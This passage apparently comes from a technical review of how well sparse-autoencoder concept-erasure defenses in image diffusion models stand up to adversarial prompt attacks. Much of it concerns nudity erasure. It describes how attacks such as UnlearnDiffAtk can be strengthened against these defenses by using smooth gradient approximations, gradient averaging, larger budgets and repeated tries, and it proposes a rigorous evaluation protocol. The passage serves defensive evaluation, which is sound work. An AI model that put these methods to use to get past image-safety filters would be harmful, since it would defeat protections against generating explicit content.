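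In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's usual edit with patch replacement on 47 pairs of pictures. They preferred patch replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments and the usual edit in 42. They rated both pictures bad in 231 judgments, about a fifth of the total, so patch replacement doesn't reliably give a clean picture either.

### How damage lowers the attack success rate

On I2P, Cywiński and Deja ignored NudeNet detections with a confidence below 0.6. A gray blob contains no body parts, so it counts as a failed attack, and a defense that returned a gray rectangle for every prompt would have an attack success rate of 0%.

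SAEmnesia's nudity test came close to this. Cassano and colleagues first reported that the method effectively suppressed nudity on I2P, cutting detections of exposed body parts from 743 with the undefended model to 47. In a later study, they found artifacts in 98% of the pictures. Patch replacement lowered that rate to 39.7% and the number of detections to 27.

The damage did not show up in the usual quality scores. On COCO captions, SAEmnesia had an FID of 14.7 and a CLIPScore of 31.0, compared with 14.0 and 31.3 for the undefended model. Presumably, captions of everyday photographs seldom activate the nudity feature, so they rarely trigger the edit.

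Cassano and colleagues plot SAeUron's artifact rate in the nudity test but don't state it in the text. Cywiński and Deja don't report how many of the images used to calculate the 1.40% were intact.

A service operator may not mind returning a gray picture when someone asks for nudity, since this works much like a refusal. But SAeUron also damages pictures it should leave alone. When it erased an object from UnlearnCanvas, pictures of the other objects had an average FID of 50.6, which fell to 34.9 with patch replacement. The damage also gives no protection against an input that avoids triggering the ablation.

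Gentler settings give cleaner pictures but may erase less. For the example pictures in a conference talk on SAEmnesia, Cassano used a multiplier of −1 and only the final 25 denoising steps, which is much gentler than the settings used for the benchmark scores. So robustness and picture quality need to be measured at the same settings.

### Detectors err in both directions

A classifier can mistake part of a concept for the whole. When Shi and colleagues added cat features to erased models, some pictures filled with fur but showed no cat, and others had only an eye and a nose at the edge. The classifier typically gave these pictures a cat probability of 0.1 to 0.2. The cutoff was 0.25, so a slightly lower one would have counted many of them as cats. Classifiers can also confuse related objects. A motorcycle scored up to 0.41 as a bicycle and a car up to 0.52 as a truck, so Shi and colleagues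 set the cutoffs at 0.6 for bicycles and 0.7 for trucks.

Classifiers that must choose from a fixed list of labels make further mistakes. A style classifier with five options gave almost uniform orange pictures a Van Gogh score of 0.84 to 0.93, because the other four labels fitted even less well. Only a strict cutoff of 0.951 excluded them. Another test used 24 sampler settings per prompt and kept the best result, and its CLIP-based classifier accepted some completely black pictures. Repeated attempts therefore give an attacker more chances to exploit the detector's errors as well as the model's weaknesses.

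A detector with a strict cutoff can miss concepts that are present in an image. In Shi and colleagues' fresh test on cats, the detector found a cat in fewer than half of the original model's pictures, while people recognized a cat in 18 of 20. The detector and the people may have judged different pictures, but the gap suggests that the detector missed about half of the cats.

The object classifier in UnlearnCanvas can misjudge a ruined image in either direction. Erasure counts as successful if the classifier labels the image as any object other than the erased one, and the attack counts as successful if the label happens to match the erased object.

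The total number of nudity detections can hide a change in what the pictures show. With SAeUron's features, patch replacement raised the total only from 18 to 21, but detections of female breasts rose from 4 to 9. With SAEmnesia's features, 18 of the 27 remaining detections were of armpits and bellies. Counts this small are uncertain, but they show why tests should report explicit nudity separately.

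### Blocked gradients

The attack itself may also be weak. UnlearnDiffAtk relies on gradients, and feature ablation contains steps that can make them misleading or remove them.

Neither Cywiński and Deja nor Cassano and colleagues report whether the gradients passed through the autoencoder. The attack could have worked in any of these ways:

- The intervention was on, and the software computed gradients through it. This is a fully adaptive attack.
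- The intervention was on, but the software treated its output as a constant, as happens if the programmer turns off gradient tracking for the autoencoder. The gradients then reach the prompt only through parts of the denoiser that bypass the edit.
- The intervention was off during the search and on only when the finished prompts were tested. The attack then optimized prompts against the undefended model.

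Even a fully adaptive attack could have difficulty with SAeUron's gate. In the earlier dog example, the edit multiplies the feature by −16 when its strength is above 0.04, so the gradient there is −16. An attacker who wants more "dog" in the output would follow this gradient and weaken the feature. This initially helps, because the output is highest when the feature is just weak enough to close the gate. Once the gate closes, the gradient is +1, so the attacker strengthens the feature again. When its strength passes 0.04, the output drops to about −0.64, a jump that the gradient doesn't reflect.

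TopK hides information from the attacker in another way, by keeping only the 32 strongest features and setting the rest, along with their gradients, to zero. If the implementation adds the reconstruction error back, the attacker can still use gradients through the rest of the activation. Otherwise, gradients pass through the block only through the 32 active features. Patch replacement adds randomness because it can copy different patches each time the same prompt is run.

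The attack's objective may also be a poor match for SAeUron. Zhang and colleagues' attack scores each prompt using a noisy picture of the concept, and that picture can open SAeUron's gate regardless of the prompt. The resulting damage may then dominate the noise estimate, so the prompt has little influence on the score. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Blocked gradients can't explain all of SAeUron's success, though. Even with useless gradients, the attack would still try up to 40 prompts, and that many tries with random text broke ESD more than half the time. SAeUron's 1.40% therefore suggests that it resists at least near-random variations of a prompt.

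### Why attacks must adapt to the defense

Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a major machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

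When a step in a defense blocks gradients, an attacker can run the real defense in the forward pass but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradients. For a randomized defense, the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws. An attacker could use the first technique against SAeUron's gate and both against patch replacement.

They also list warning signs of blocked gradients, such as an attack working better without access to the defense than with it. For example, when P4D was used against Safe Latent Diffusion, prompts found with the defense switched off succeeded more often than prompts found with it on.

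In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defenses, most of which the designers had already tested with attacks they considered adaptive. They argue that no standard attack works well on every defense, so an attacker has to study each one and build an attack around its weakest part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for language models. Its attacks bypassed twelve defenses, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original evaluations of most of those defenses had found rates near zero.

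By this standard, running UnlearnDiffAtk with its usual settings is only a first test of feature ablation.

### Small budgets

An attack can also fail because it stops too early or searches in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 67 combinations of concept and weight-editing method. UnlearnDiffAtk, which needed about 400 gradient computations per prompt, succeeded 42% of the time on average. Concept inversion, which trained an embedding for 5,000 steps per combination, succeeded 66% of the time.

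The gap was much wider in some cases. Against one version of ESD that had erased nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8% of the time and concept inversion 40%. Against another version that had erased cats, UnlearnDiffAtk did better, with 95% compared with 68% for concept inversion. A low score for one attack can therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model, even when the defense contains no gates or other steps that block gradients.

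Repeated tries alone can greatly raise the success rate. It averaged 39% in the test with 24 sampler settings, compared with 4% for a single try. Some of the extra successes may be detector errors, such as those on the black pictures.

Budgets remain small in recent work. For their 2026 tests of ReCARE, Kim and colleagues kept UnlearnDiffAtk's usual 40 iterations.

### A test that could tell the explanations apart

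No single measurement can separate real erasure from damage, detector errors and a weak attack, but the following steps could do so together.

1. **Fix the settings first.** Use the same features, multiplier and denoising steps for the attack prompts, the ordinary prompts and the quality tests. Choose the detector's cutoff on separate pictures.
2. **Include the undefended model.** Run it on the same prompts and seeds, and measure robustness only on prompts for which it draws the concept.
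3. **Judge the concept and the picture separately.** Count how many pictures are intact without the concept, intact with it, broken without it and broken with it. Use a detector that can report that nothing is present. Ask at least three people to judge a random sample from each condition without telling them which condition it comes from.
4. **Ablate random features too.** Move the activations by the same distance at the same positions, but along features unrelated to the concept. If this stops the attack equally often, the protection probably comes from damage. Shi and colleagues used a similar control when they added features to erased models.
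5. **Check the gradients.** Change the prompt's embedding slightly and compare the predicted change in the attack's score with the actual change. Then run the attack with exact gradients, with smooth approximations of TopK and the gate, and with the intervention switched off during the search. Test every finished prompt with the intervention on, and count a prompt as broken if any version succeeds.
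6. **Increase the budget.** Compare 40, 400 and 3,000 iterations, with several restarts, until the success rate stops rising. Give random text the same number of tries.
7. **Attack a defense known to be weak.** The same code should break ESD on about three quarters of the nudity prompts. It should also break a version of SAeUron with a deliberate gap, such as one important feature left out of the ablation. If it can't, its failure against the full defense means little.

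Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation for a low attack success rate | Pictures after the attack | Ablating random features instead | Better gradients and a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defense removed the concept | Intact, without the concept | The concept returns | Success stays low |
| The defense ruined the pictures | Broken | Pictures are also broken | Success may stay low |
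| The detector missed the concept | People see the concept | The detector may miss it here too | People see more successes than the detector counts |
| The attack was too weak | Intact, without the concept | The concept returns | Success rises |

Real results may mix these patterns, so the four counts from step 3 are more useful than a single success rate. Stable pictures and a flat success curve would be good evidence of erasure, though a new kind of attack could still succeed.

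The main obstacle is computing time. At 26 minutes per prompt for 40 iterations, a run on 143 prompts takes about 62 hours on one graphics card, and ten times as many iterations would take about 620 hours. A tester could run the longer search on 30 randomly chosen prompts in about 130 hours, but even if every attack failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.
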